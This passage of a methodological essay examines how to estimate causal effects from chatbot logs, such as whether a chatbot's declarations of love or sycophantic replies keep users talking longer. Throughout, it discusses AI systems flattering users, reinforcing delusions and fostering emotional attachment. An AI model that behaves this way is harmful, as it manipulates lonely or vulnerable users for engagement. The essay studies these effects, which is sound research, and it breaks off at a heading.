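The case-crossover design also assumes that the effect is brief. If a declaration of love at turn 30 is still keeping the user in the conversation at turn 40, then turn 40 is a poor comparison for turn 30. Researchers therefore leave a gap, called a wash-out window, between the two periods. In the model Mehta and colleagues fitted, a chatbot's delusional message had almost no influence on the user after three or four turns. Ten turns would be a reasonable gap if the effect of a declaration of love fades as quickly, but nobody has established that it does. A longer gap gives the effect more time to fade, but it also leaves more time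 for the user's mood or the chatbot's behaviour to change.

The behaviour should also start and stop within a conversation. If a chatbot declared love in every reply once it had started, no conversation could have the behaviour at the control turn but not at the exit turn. The odds ratio would then have a denominator of zero and be infinite, even if users ignored every declaration. The same happens if an analyst records whether the behaviour has appeared so far instead of whether it appears in the current reply. Hazard models can use either measure, but the case-crossover design needs the one for the current reply.

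Persistence can bias estimates even when it is much less extreme than this. Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug for at least 60 days in a row, with a true rate ratio of 4.0. The standard regression gave estimates as high as 7.8. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which extends the simple ratio above to several control periods, removed this bias.

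Another source of error can change the size of an estimated effect but cannot produce one where none exists. In one simulation by Shahn and colleagues, a rare hidden condition, comparable to a blood clot, greatly raised the risk in two consecutive periods. The true hazard ratio was 2, but the design gave about 2.8. In a second version, exposure lasted much longer than its effect, and the estimate was 1.84. A train about to arrive is a similar hidden condition for a chatbot user, who will probably leave within a turn or two whatever the chatbot writes.

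Shahn and colleagues' proof also requires the event to be rare, but here the event is the end of the conversation, and every conversation ends. They conclude that the design is safer for testing whether there is any effect than for estimating its size. When the behaviour has no effect, rarity doesn't matter, and the hidden condition causes no bias. A trend in the behaviour still causes bias, as does anything that varies from turn to turn and affects both the behaviour and the user's chance of leaving.

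### Before and after the first declaration

An event study shows in more detail what happened around the behaviour. The analyst lines up conversations at the chatbot's first declaration of love and plots an outcome, such as words per user message, for the turns before and after it. The number of messages remaining would again be useless as the outcome, because it falls by one with each message in every conversation.

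The main reason to draw the plot is to see the turns before the declaration. In the invented figures below, both groups average 20 words before the declaration and 32 after it, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 12 words in each.

| User's message | Group A, words | Group B, words |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth before the declaration | 20 | 14 |
| Third before | 20 | 18 |
| Second before | 20 | 22 |
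| Last before | 20 | 26 |
| First after | 32 | 30 |
| Second after | 32 | 34 |

In group A, messages get longer only after the declaration. In group B, they were already growing by four words a turn and continue at that rate, which suggests that increasing involvement produced both the longer messages and the declaration. Steady message length before the declaration is evidence against a gradual cause like this, but it doesn't rule out a sudden one. For example, a user may write that their father has just died, receive an unusually loving reply, and then write at length because of the death.

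The points after the declaration can also mislead because some users have left. If half the users write 10 words per message and half write 30, and all the brief writers leave after the declaration, the average rises from 20 to 30 without anyone writing more. The analyst can restrict the plot to people who stayed throughout, but that leaves out anyone the declaration drove away.

Zhu and colleagues compared the wording of 246 people's conversations before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They found that each person's last few GPT-3.5 conversations were clearly less similar to their first few GPT-4 conversations than to one another, and suggested that a new model may start people exploring again. But the comparison across models also covers a longer stretch of conversations, and conversations further apart may differ more even when the model stays the same. Repeating the calculation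 at a false switching point, halfway through each person's GPT-3.5 use, would show how much of the difference to expect without a new model.

### Following people for months

Studies that survey the same people several times often use a cross-lagged panel model. In each wave, the model predicts both chatbot use and loneliness from earlier use and earlier loneliness. The cross-lagged coefficients, from loneliness to later use and from use to later loneliness, are meant to separate the two directions of causation.

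The basic version confuses stable differences with change. People who are always lonely and always use chatbots heavily can produce a cross-lagged coefficient even if neither changes the other. The random-intercept version, which Hamaker and colleagues proposed in 2015, therefore splits each measurement into three parts:

use in wave t = average for the wave + the person's usual level + u(t)

loneliness in wave t = average for the wave + the person's usual level + l(t)

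The terms u(t) and l(t) are the person's departures from their own usual level. The model then relates only these departures:

u(t) = a × u(t − 1) + b × l(t − 1) + error

l(t) = c × l(t − 1) + d × u(t − 1) + error

A positive b means that people use chatbots more than usual after being lonelier than usual. A positive d means that they are lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. According to *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*, the model needs at least three waves of data and cannot account for confounders that change over time. According to *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, it can also be unstable when the sample is small and there are fewer than four waves. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, distinguishes the within-person relations that the model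 estimates from causation.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the most relevant survey with enough waves. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 adults in four countries answered at least one of four surveys, given four months apart, and 979 answered all of them. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and greater use predicted more isolation four months after that.

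With a broader measure of social connection, only the first direction appeared. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that chatbot use is unlikely to change people's more stable view of themselves. That is plausible, but so is chance, because the study was exploratory and only one of the two outcomes showed the effect. Folk and Dunn also urge caution. They recorded major life events such as break-ups, but a difficult few months at work could still raise both isolation and chatbot use.

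Studies with less detailed timing are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavier use at the second survey went with lower well-being at that time. But earlier use had no significant direct link to later well-being once the model included later use. The proposed path from use to lower well-being therefore depends on use and well-being measured at the same time, and unhappy people may simply have used the chatbot more. With only two surveys, the study could not have used the random-intercept model to remove each person's usual levels.

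*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) found that, among 3,533 Japanese adults, asking ChatGPT questions and seeking its advice were associated at a single point in time with greater loneliness and, through it, lower well-being. This association did not appear in changes over six months.

None of these surveys recorded what the chatbot wrote, so they can't show whether declarations of love lead to heavier use. With complete logs, an analyst could apply the random-intercept model to each user's weekly number of messages and weekly share of chatbot replies that contain a declaration. Weekly totals would suit an effect that builds up slowly. But if a declaration keeps somebody chatting for another half hour and the effect is gone by morning, cause and effect fall in the same week, and the model can't show which came first.

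## Can the model's own randomness stand in for an experiment?

A language model writes its reply one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The inputs (the conversation so far, any hidden instructions and the settings) fix the probabilities, but which reply the user gets depends on chance. If a researcher gave the model the same history and goodnight message twenty times, it might declare love in five replies and just wish the user a good night in the other fifteen.

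The user in the log saw only one such reply. Her loneliness may have influenced everything she typed, and therefore the probability of a declaration, but it could not influence the draw. Write H for the model's inputs, B for whether the reply contains the behaviour, and Y(1) and Y(0) for what the user would do with and without it:

B is independent of Y(1) and Y(0), given H

A chatbot's reply depends only on its inputs and chance, and an analyst can in principle have all the inputs. With those inputs, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding follows from how the software works. Researchers using other observational data usually have to take that assumption on trust. A doctor, for example, may prescribe a drug because the patient looks pale and never write that down, so the medical record lacks one of the reasons for the treatment.

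Long conversation histories hardly ever repeat, so an analyst can't rely on matching identical ones. Matching on the propensity, the probability that the reply contains the behaviour, is enough. If a conversation about poetry and one about insomnia both had a 25 per cent chance of a declaration at the next turn, chance alone determined whether each user received one, so the analyst can compare them.

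### Experiments of size one

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) build a method on this observation in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They describe each exposure as a "micro experiment" with one user, one item the user saw, and at least one other item the same system could have shown.

Their running example is a lending site where a language model writes two pitches for a loan, both tailored to the person who will read them, and chance decides which one that person sees. People who like concrete pitches tend to get concrete pitches, so a simple comparison of concrete and vague pitches would also compare different kinds of reader. The method therefore keeps only the pairs in which one pitch is concrete and the other is vague:

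effect = average outcome when the reader saw the concrete one − average outcome when the reader saw the vague one

Within these pairs, a coin toss decided which reader saw which pitch, regardless of the readers' tastes. Pairs with two concrete or two vague pitches contain no contrast, and counting them as zeros shrinks the estimated effect. If 60 per cent of pairs were like this, a true effect of 5 percentage points would look like 2.

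The paper tests the method only on an invented population, in which a recommender matches pitches to readers. As the matching gets stronger, the estimate from a regression on the pitch that readers saw moves further from the true effect. Controlling for readers' recorded preferences corrects the estimate only if the recommender uses nothing else. The comparison within pairs stays correct even when the matching depends on a trait that the analyst never sees.

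With chat logs, the analyst can produce the second item afterwards by giving the model the recorded inputs and sampling another reply. At a propensity of 0.25, the probability that only the logged reply has the behaviour is 0.25 × 0.75, and the probability that only the new reply has it is the same. Pairs that differ therefore need no weights. Athey and colleagues suggest recording the probability of each response and weighting by the relative size of the two probabilities. That is right when a system picks between two fixed candidates with unequal chances, but it would introduce a bias when the replies are two independent draws from a language model.

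### Five replies out of twenty

Sampling more replies lets the analyst use every turn instead of only the pairs that differ. If 5 of 20 resampled replies to one history declare love, the estimated propensity is 0.25. The model's token probabilities would not give this number directly, because they give the probability of one exact reply, and many differently worded replies can declare love.

One history can't show the effect on its own, so the analyst needs many turns, each with its own estimated propensity.

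In an invented set of 2,000 turns from different conversations, half have a propensity of 0.25, and the other half, from more affectionate conversations, have a propensity of 0.75. Users in the more affectionate conversations are less likely to leave, regardless of what the chatbot writes. A declaration lowers every user's chance of leaving by 4 percentage points. Each turn's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the kind of reply the user received, so a declaration at a propensity of 0.25 counts four times.

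| Propensity | Logged reply | Turns | Users who leave | Weight | Weighted turns | Weighted leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Declares love | 250 | 40 (16%) | 4 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 0.25 | Does not | 750 | 150 (20%) | 1.33 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.75 | Declares love | 750 | 60 (8%) | 1.33 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 0.75 | Does not | 250 | 30 (12%) | 4 | 1,000 | 120 |

Without weights, 10 per cent of users leave after a declaration and 18 per cent after another reply, a difference of 8 points, which is twice the true effect. With weights, the figures are 12 and 16 per cent, which gives the correct difference of 4 points. The arithmetic is the same as in weighting for involvement, but the analyst doesn't have to measure involvement or guess which users were lonely.

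Replies that nobody saw also provide a test for confounding, because they can't have affected anyone. We can sample one more reply for each of the 1,000 turns in the table where the logged reply did not declare love. Users leave 16 per cent of the time when this unseen reply declares love and 19.2 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The unseen reply predicts who leaves only because it is related to the kind of conversation it came from. Athey and colleagues propose a similar placebo test using the pitch that the reader was not shown.

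Even with 2,000 turns, the 95 per cent interval for the 4-point effect is wide, running from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. Small effects on the next turn are also hard to measure in real logs. In one part of *Worth the Wait?*, the site sometimes served a stored first answer instead of a fresh one. The estimated effect of a stored answer on the chance of a second question was +0.8 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +1.9. Only 8.8 per cent of those visitors asked a second question.

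Twenty draws also give only a rough estimate of the propensity. If 5 of the 20 are declarations, the 95 per cent interval runs from 9 to 49 per cent. The errors don't cancel, because the analyst divides by the estimate. If the true propensity is 25 per cent, the correct weight is 4, but three declarations in 20 would give 6.7 and seven would give 2.9, which average 4.8. By Athey and colleagues' approximation, weights based on 20 draws are about 15 per cent too large on average at this propensity. Counting the logged reply as a twenty-first draw removes nearly all of this bias, bringing the average weight for a logged declaration to 3.99.

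The paper also offers an exact solution. The analyst keeps sampling replies until the kind the user saw has come up a chosen number of times, say five, then divides the total number of draws by that number. If it took 23 draws to get five, the weight is 4.6. Individual weights still vary, but their average is exactly right.

### From one message to a whole conversation

The 4-point difference is the effect of one message at one point in a conversation, averaged over the histories that this chatbot and these users produced. A chatbot's first declaration of love may affect someone more than its fortieth, so the same message could have a different average effect if the chatbot declared love every day. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) makes the same point about health apps, where the effect of one prompt depends on the policy that produced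 the earlier ones.

In those trials, researchers deliberately introduce the kind of randomness that chat logs contain by accident. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, an app that sent inactive adults suggestions to take a short walk or move about. At each decision point, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or didn't, with probabilities the researchers had set in advance. A chatbot company could run the same kind of trial, and it would then know the propensity without having to estimate it afterwards.

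The single-turn weights also work for later outcomes, such as the number of turns that follow. The estimate then includes all the later effects of the message, such as any further declarations it leads to. But Athey and colleagues consider only one exposure at a time. Estimating what would happen if the chatbot behaved differently at every turn requires multiplying the weights across turns.

This quickly reduces precision. Suppose 10,000 conversations all have a propensity of 0.25 at every turn, and the analyst wants to know what would happen if the propensity were lower. The table shows the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision.

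| Propensity under the new policy | Over 1 turn | Over 10 turns | Over 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9,870 | 8,760 | 5,160 |
| 0.125 | 9,230 | 4,490 | 180 |
| 0 (no declarations) | 7,500 | 560 | Fewer than 1 |

The bottom row is easy to check. Only conversations with no declaration in the first ten turns show what a chatbot without declarations would do over those turns. About 560 of the 10,000 conversations reach turn 10 without one by chance, and almost none reach turn 50. Logs can therefore support estimates for small changes in policy or short stretches of conversation, but estimating the effect of a ban on declarations throughout long conversations requires a real experiment.

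### Inputs that the log leaves out

All of this requires the resampled replies to come from the same distribution as the logged reply. The model version, the settings and every input must match, including inputs the user never saw.

Omitting an instruction that was the same for every user makes the propensities wrong, but omitting an input that differs between users is worse because it can bring confounding back. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, describes how ChatGPT saves memory entries for use in later conversations. If an entry records that a user's husband has died, it may make a tender reply more likely, and her grief may also keep her talking longer. An analyst who resamples without the entry would treat her as comparable to someone who typed similar words but isn't bereaved.

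Outside researchers usually sample replies through an API, which is meant for software developers, whereas most users talk to the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, with another model playing the user. GPT-4o's negative behaviours, which included flattery and reinforcing delusions, were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the behaviours were more intense in the app. ChatGPT also routes some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, and Kirgis and colleagues say this routing can't be tested automatically at scale.

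The direction of the error isn't predictable either, so an analyst can't correct API propensities with a standard adjustment. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 replies from four chatbots to stories about personal conflicts. The odds that ChatGPT accepted a user's questionable framing of the conflict were 7.56 times as high in the app as through the API. But when they gave DeepSeek both people's versions of the same dispute, it cleared both of blame in 43 per cent of cases in the app and 82.3 per cent through the API.

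Providers also change and withdraw models. Kirgis and colleagues found that one GPT-5 endpoint showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. Athey and colleagues note that, as of 2026, providers had kept most but not all older models available. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with downloadable weights, since they can keep a copy indefinitely.

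Researchers can detect some mismatches from the logs. Among turns with an estimated propensity near 0.25, about a quarter of the logged replies should contain the behaviour. If half of them do, the resampled replies come from a different distribution than the logged ones.

Some of the data needed already exist for the conversations behind the original finding. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave logged histories from 18 of the 19 participants to current models and to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Delusional behaviours appeared in 50.3 per cent of GPT-4o's new replies, compared with 86.2 per cent of the originals. For messages about the relationship with the user, the figures were 36.0 and 67.0 per cent.

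Some of this apparent failure is to be expected, because the researchers chose these stretches of conversation for original replies that showed the behaviour. Even an identical model would show it less often on a second draw, just as most people chosen for rolling a six won't roll another. The new runs also lacked system prompts, memory and everything before a window of up to 20 messages. A fair test would select turns at random and restore as many inputs as possible. It would also sample many replies per history, since the study's single reply is not enough to estimate how likely the behaviour was after that history.

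The estimates could pass the test even if some inputs were missing. Suppose two equally large groups of users have the same estimated propensity of 0.25, but stored memories make the true figure 0.05 for one group and 0.45 for the other. A quarter of their combined logged replies will contain the behaviour, as predicted, but comparing replies with and without it will still mix its effect with that of the users' circumstances.

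A company can avoid most of these problems by generating an extra reply during the conversation, from the live inputs, and storing it without showing it to the user. Athey and colleagues suggest doing this for only a sample of exchanges to limit the cost.

### When the reply is almost certain

Propensities close to 0 or 1 produce very large weights here too, so Athey and colleagues drop the cases that have them, and the result applies only to the remaining cases.

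This could exclude the harmful conversations that matter most. A model that has declared love in each of its last fifty replies will probably do so again. The logs then contain almost no reserved replies at that point, and resampling can't make up for this because no user responded to the resampled replies.

Klem and Peters give a rough idea of how much a popular app's replies to the same message vary. They submitted each story to each app three times, and for the three behaviours that a model judged, the model gave all three replies the same label in 75.8 per cent of cases. That implies that two replies to the same story would differ about 16 per cent of the time, so roughly one turn in six would yield a usable pair. When the chatbots had to give a one-word verdict on both sides of a dispute, the three results agreed in 91.4 per cent of cases, which implies a usable pair from about one turn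 in seventeen. These were replies to single messages, and replies in long romantic conversations may vary more or less.

The amount of variation also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, which leaves almost no random variation for a natural experiment. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently a small Llama model refused 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that starts the random draws. The model made the same decision every time for 68 per cent of the requests. When only the seed varied, the share of requests with inconsistent decisions ranged from 5.1 to 23.6 per cent, depending on the temperature.

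### What else changes with the behaviour

The draw selects a whole reply, so it doesn't solve the feature bundling that Fresh and Shin describe. The estimate measures the combined effect of a declaration and any warmth, length or questions that usually come with it in this model's replies. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the relevant quantity for a platform deciding whether to steer its system towards a feature. It is less useful for judging a rule that would remove declarations but leave the warmth and questions in place.

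One partial solution is to keep only pairs in which one reply declares love and the other doesn't, but both are about equally long and warm. This works if the model sometimes writes such pairs. If every declaration comes in a warm reply and every other reply is cool, more sampling can't separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of the warmth.

Adjusting for a language model's numerical representation of a text is a poor way to control for all the text's other features at once, because the representation also encodes the behaviour being studied (*The Confounder Trap*, 2026). It therefore predicts almost perfectly which replies contain the behaviour, leaving no comparable replies without it. The paper proposes masking the words that carry the behaviour before computing the representation. That could work for "I love you" but would be harder when a chatbot's claim to be sentient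 runs through a whole reply. The method in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead learns a smaller summary of the text's other features and adjusts for that.

### Why regenerated replies are not random comparisons

ChatGPT's "regenerate" button draws a second reply for the same user and the same history, but this isn't a clean experiment, because the user read the first reply before asking for another and then chose which branch to continue.

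People who ask again are often dissatisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who received a list of prompts for phone wallpapers and repeated the request, adding only the word "Best". That user retyped the request instead of pressing the button, but probably for a similar reason.

A hypothetical example with 1,600 users shows the bias this can cause. Each reply has a 25 per cent chance of declaring love and does not affect whether anyone leaves. Half of the users are eager for affection. If the first reply contains no declaration, they regenerate it once and continue from the second. Ten per cent of this half leave at the next turn. The other half never regenerate, and 30 per cent of them leave at the next turn.

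The branches that users continued from contain a declaration for 350 eager users and 200 others. Of these 550 users, 17.3 per cent leave, compared with 21.4 per cent of the other 1,050. The declaration appears to keep people talking only because eager users gave themselves a second chance of receiving one.

The branches can't simply replace resampling for estimating propensities either. If the true propensity is 25 per cent and a user regenerates until a declaration appears, the share of stored replies with a declaration averages 46 per cent.

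The analyst's rule for choosing a branch can also bias the data. Moore and colleagues' fallback is to keep the deepest branch, so they would keep a warm reply that led to forty more messages over a cool one that led to two. This builds a link between warmth and length into the data.

A sounder comparison uses the first reply at every fork, whether or not the user kept it, and counts a user as having stayed if they continued on any branch. In the invented group, 20 per cent of users leave whether or not the first reply contains a declaration, so this comparison correctly shows no effect. It requires the original export with all its branches.

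## Can instruments and natural experiments separate the two directions?

Using the model's own randomness requires access to the model and its full input before each reply, which outside researchers rarely have. An instrument is something outside the conversation that changes how often the behaviour occurs, such as a company's random choice of which model each user talks to. Using one requires less information, because the analyst doesn't have to know why the chatbot declared love in any particular reply.

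An instrument has to meet four conditions, which *Generative AI in Action* (2026) lists for a simple case, a field experiment at Alibaba. The company gave randomly chosen customer-service agents access to an AI assistant. Access did not guarantee use, so the researchers treated access as an instrument for use.

Using the choice of model as an instrument for declarations of love requires four conditions. Relevance means that one model declares love more often than the other. Independence means that the choice of model is unrelated to anything else that affects conversation length, which random assignment ensures. Exclusion means that the model affects length only through the declarations. Monotonicity means that the more affectionate model would also declare love in any conversation where the other would.

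### The Wald ratio

Write Z = 1 for users who get the affectionate model and Z = 0 for those who get the reserved one. B₁ and B₀ record whether a given conversation would contain the behaviour with each model, and Y(1) and Y(0) are its lengths with and without the behaviour. If exclusion holds, the choice of model changes the length only where it changes the behaviour:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) × (B₁ − B₀)]

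Under monotonicity, B₁ − B₀ is 1 in the conversations where the choice of model makes the difference and 0 everywhere else. The right side is therefore the share of such conversations multiplied by the average effect in them. That share is also the gap between the two models in how often the behaviour occurs, so dividing by the gap leaves the effect:

effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[B | Z = 1] − E[B | Z = 0])

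The Wald ratio divides the difference in mean conversation length between two models by the difference in the share of their conversations that contain the behaviour. In an invented example, the behaviour appears in 20 per cent of conversations with an affectionate model and 8 per cent of those with a reserved one, and the mean lengths are 30 and 27 messages. The ratio is 3 / 0.12, or 25 extra messages per affected conversation.

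The estimate of 25 applies only to the 12 per cent of conversations that would contain the behaviour with one model but not the other. Another 8 per cent would contain it with either model, perhaps because the user asks for a love scene, and the ratio does not measure the behaviour's effect in them. Economists therefore call the result a local average treatment effect.

Loneliness can't bias the ratio, because both groups contain the same share of lonely users. Length may also help to produce the behaviour, but this feedback doesn't bias the ratio if the model affects length only through the behaviour (the exclusion restriction), because the company chose the model before the conversation began. Measuring the effect of length on behaviour requires a second instrument, one that shifts length.

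This method gives less precise estimates. If conversation lengths have a standard deviation of 40 messages, 10,000 conversations per model give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 16 to 34 extra messages. With 1,000 per model, the interval runs from about 4 fewer to 54 more.

### When the models also differ in speed

Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but the models still differ in other ways. Suppose the affectionate model is also faster, and its speed adds 2 messages to the average conversation. Then only 1 of the 3 extra messages comes from the behaviour, and the estimate falls from 25 to about 8. Dividing by 0.12 multiplies any such error by more than eight.

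A difference in speed can also create the gap in behaviour that the analyst divides by, because it changes how long conversations last. Suppose both models declare love in 1 per cent of replies and no user reacts to it. Every conversation has 30 messages (15 replies) with the faster model and 26 messages (13 replies) with the slower one. About 14.0 per cent of the faster model's conversations then contain at least one declaration, against 12.2 per cent of the slower model's. The Wald ratio is 4 messages divided by 1.75 percentage points, or about 230 extra messages per affected conversation, although the true effect is zero.

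An analyst can prevent this by counting only declarations of love in the chatbot's first reply, since the conversation's length can't have caused those. But a model that declares love in its first reply will probably do so again later, and the ratio would wrongly include the effects of those later declarations in the effect of the first.

A company could slow the faster model down, but it would be harder to equalise the models' warmth, reply length and number of questions. The bundled features that worried Fresh and Shin therefore violate the exclusion restriction here.

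### Users who react in opposite ways

Monotonicity can fail because users also shape the conversation. Fresh and Shin warn that an adversarial chatbot may make some conversations more hostile and others friendlier. Similarly, a shy user may recoil from an affectionate chatbot's early warmth and ask only practical questions, so the chatbot never makes a declaration. With the reserved model, the same user might have opened up slowly and eventually received one.

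The invented figures below keep the totals of 20 and 8 per cent but include some users of this kind.

| When the conversation contains a declaration | Share of conversations | Messages that the declaration adds |
|---|---|---|
| With either model | 4% | Any number |
| Only with the affectionate model | 16% | 5 |
| Only with the reserved model | 4% | 40 |
| With neither model | 76% | None |

The affectionate model adds 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 messages to the average conversation through the declarations it causes, and loses 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 through those it prevents. The net change is −0.8 messages, and dividing by 0.12 gives about −7. So the analyst would conclude that declarations shorten conversations, although they lengthen every conversation in which the choice of model determines whether a declaration occurs.

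The condition still holds, however, if users react differently to the declaration itself. If the declaration lengthens conversations by 60 messages for half of the affected users and shortens them by 10 for the other half, the ratio is 25, which is the correct average even though no affected user's conversation changes by that amount.

### The counsellors of Crisis Text Line

The founding study of this approach for conversations is *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, by Justine Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil. It examined which habits make human counsellors at Crisis Text Line effective. Counsellors chose their own shifts, but within a shift the platform assigned them to texters at random. The counsellor was therefore an instrument for the kind of conversation a texter had.

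The researchers used the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. They measured success in two ways. One was the texter's rating, which only 29 per cent of conversations received. The other was whether the conversation reached a proper close, as 72 per cent did, or ended because the texter stopped answering.

In the initial, naive comparison, conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages, against 20.0 for those that texters abandoned. Abandoned conversations are short almost by definition, so this difference is weak evidence that counsellors should keep people talking.

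Averaging over each counsellor's conversations does not remove the problem, because a counsellor who happens to get several talkative, cooperative texters will have both longer conversations and more proper endings. The researchers therefore measured habits in a counsellor's even-numbered conversations and success in the odd-numbered ones, since luck in one half does not predict luck in the other. This split did not correct for differences between shifts. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75 per cent of conversations closed properly, compared with 68 per cent between noon and 6 p.m., so a night worker would look better in both halves. So they finally compared only counsellors who had worked the same shift.

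| Comparison | What it removes | Link between longer conversations and proper endings |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation by conversation | Nothing | 28.4 messages against 20.0 |
| Counsellors' averages | Oddities of single conversations | Strong |
| Habits and success from separate conversations | Luck in who texted | Much weaker |
| The same, within shifts | Differences between shifts | Not significant |

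The result for positive language was similar. It was associated with better outcomes in the naive comparison, but this seems to be mostly because counsellors find more to be positive about when people are easier to help. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words more closely still predicted better ratings after all the corrections.

The remaining links were modest. For pairs of counsellors on the same shift, a model used their habits in their first 40 conversations to predict which would get better ratings in the next 40, and was right 56.6 per cent of the time. For proper endings it was right 50.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In a simulation that gave every conversation to the most promising quarter of counsellors, ratings improved in 74 per cent of shifts, but proper endings did not improve significantly.

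Assignment within shifts was not perfectly random, because the platform gave priority to clear cases of suicidal thinking. The researchers also estimated the effect of getting a counsellor who tends to write more, which is not the effect of writing more. They warn that wordiness may only be a sign of eloquence, in which case telling counsellors to write longer messages might achieve nothing. Because a counsellor brings many habits to a conversation, counsellor assignment violates the exclusion restriction as an instrument for any one of them.

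An analyst could apply this design to chatbots by treating each model version as a counsellor. They would measure how often a version declares love in one set of conversations and how long people talk to it in another set. But a company offers only a handful of versions at a time, whereas the platform had thousands of counsellors. With only two versions, the analyst couldn't separate the effect of the declarations from the effect of any other difference between the versions.

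### Random routing, and users who choose for themselves

Companies already randomly assign users when they test a new version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with one that turned out to be too flattering. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) also reports a field experiment with random assignment, in which a relational persona on a chatbot platform raised the number of sessions by about 7 per cent and their total duration by about 11 per cent.

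Those are sound estimates of the persona's effect. Dividing them by a change in the number of declarations would be much less sound, because a persona affects every reply, not just the declarations. When the exclusion restriction is this doubtful, it is better to report the effect of the assignment itself, which is a policy effect.

Users often choose the model themselves. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a severe backlash. Some protesters had described GPT-4o as a companion. Comparing the two models' conversation lengths after that would partly measure differences between users who had missed GPT-4o as a companion and other users.

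Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, analysed what logs of self-chosen models can contribute. They combine three sources: a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replay, in which every candidate model answers the recorded requests again. The experiment shows how people respond to a given answer to a given request, and replay shows which answers each model would give:

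value of model a for request x = average, over a's replayed answers m, of the experimental outcome for (x, m)

They prove that the experiment and replay are enough to identify this value. The formula doesn't include the log, so the log can only make the estimate less noisy, and in their tests this benefit was limited. One test drew an artificial log and experiment from a stored pool of news article summaries by 20 models. It measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised outcomes, the shortfall was 0.017 using the experiment alone and 0.013 when a log of 2,000 entries was added. With 200, the experiment alone did slightly better than any method that used the log.

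The proof applies to single exchanges and assumes that, given the request and the model, nothing hidden about the user influences the answer. Jin and Syrgkanis say that this assumption generally fails over several rounds, because the user's state shapes each new message and therefore each later answer. Their method could therefore estimate how a model's first reply affects whether the user writes again, but not how it affects the length of the whole conversation. The method also can't separate the effect of declarations from the effects of other differences between the models.

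### Updates

A model update resembles an instrument because it changes the chatbot's behaviour for all users at once, but a before-and-after comparison also captures anything else that changed over the same period. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about therapy and emotional attachment on a ChatGPT forum became much more common after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Such posts had existed since at least March 2023, and a growing, changing population of users could have produced part of the rise without any change in the model.

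Regression discontinuity in time, which compares the days just before and after a launch, is of limited help. It assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at launch, but marketing campaigns and press coverage also jump that day, as *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) points out.

The makeup of public logs can also change abruptly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined WildChat-4.8M, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found a surge after September 2024 in conversations with identical openings. Templates, defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations, account for 39 per cent of the collection. A before-and-after comparison across that date could therefore end up comparing conversations written by people with conversations generated by scripts.

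The abrupt switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 is probably the most tempting natural experiment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) used it to study public reactions, many of which described losing a trusted partner. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched app-store reviews of Character.AI to the version in use at the time. Both papers study what people said about an update, which can't show whether their conversations became shorter.

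When an update reaches some users later than others, the later group serves as a comparison group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used such a rollout at Change.org, where users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. It applied difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries.

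Suppose a chatbot update reaches one region before another, and average conversation length rises from 20 to 24 messages in the early region and from 18 to 20 in the late one. The update's estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 messages. If the share of conversations with the behaviour also rose by 8 percentage points more in the early region, the Wald ratio is 2 / 0.08, which is again 25. This assumes that both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the update affected length only through the behaviour. The Change.org researchers avoided the second assumption by estimating the effect of access to the tool rather than of its use.

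### Comparing users of the same version

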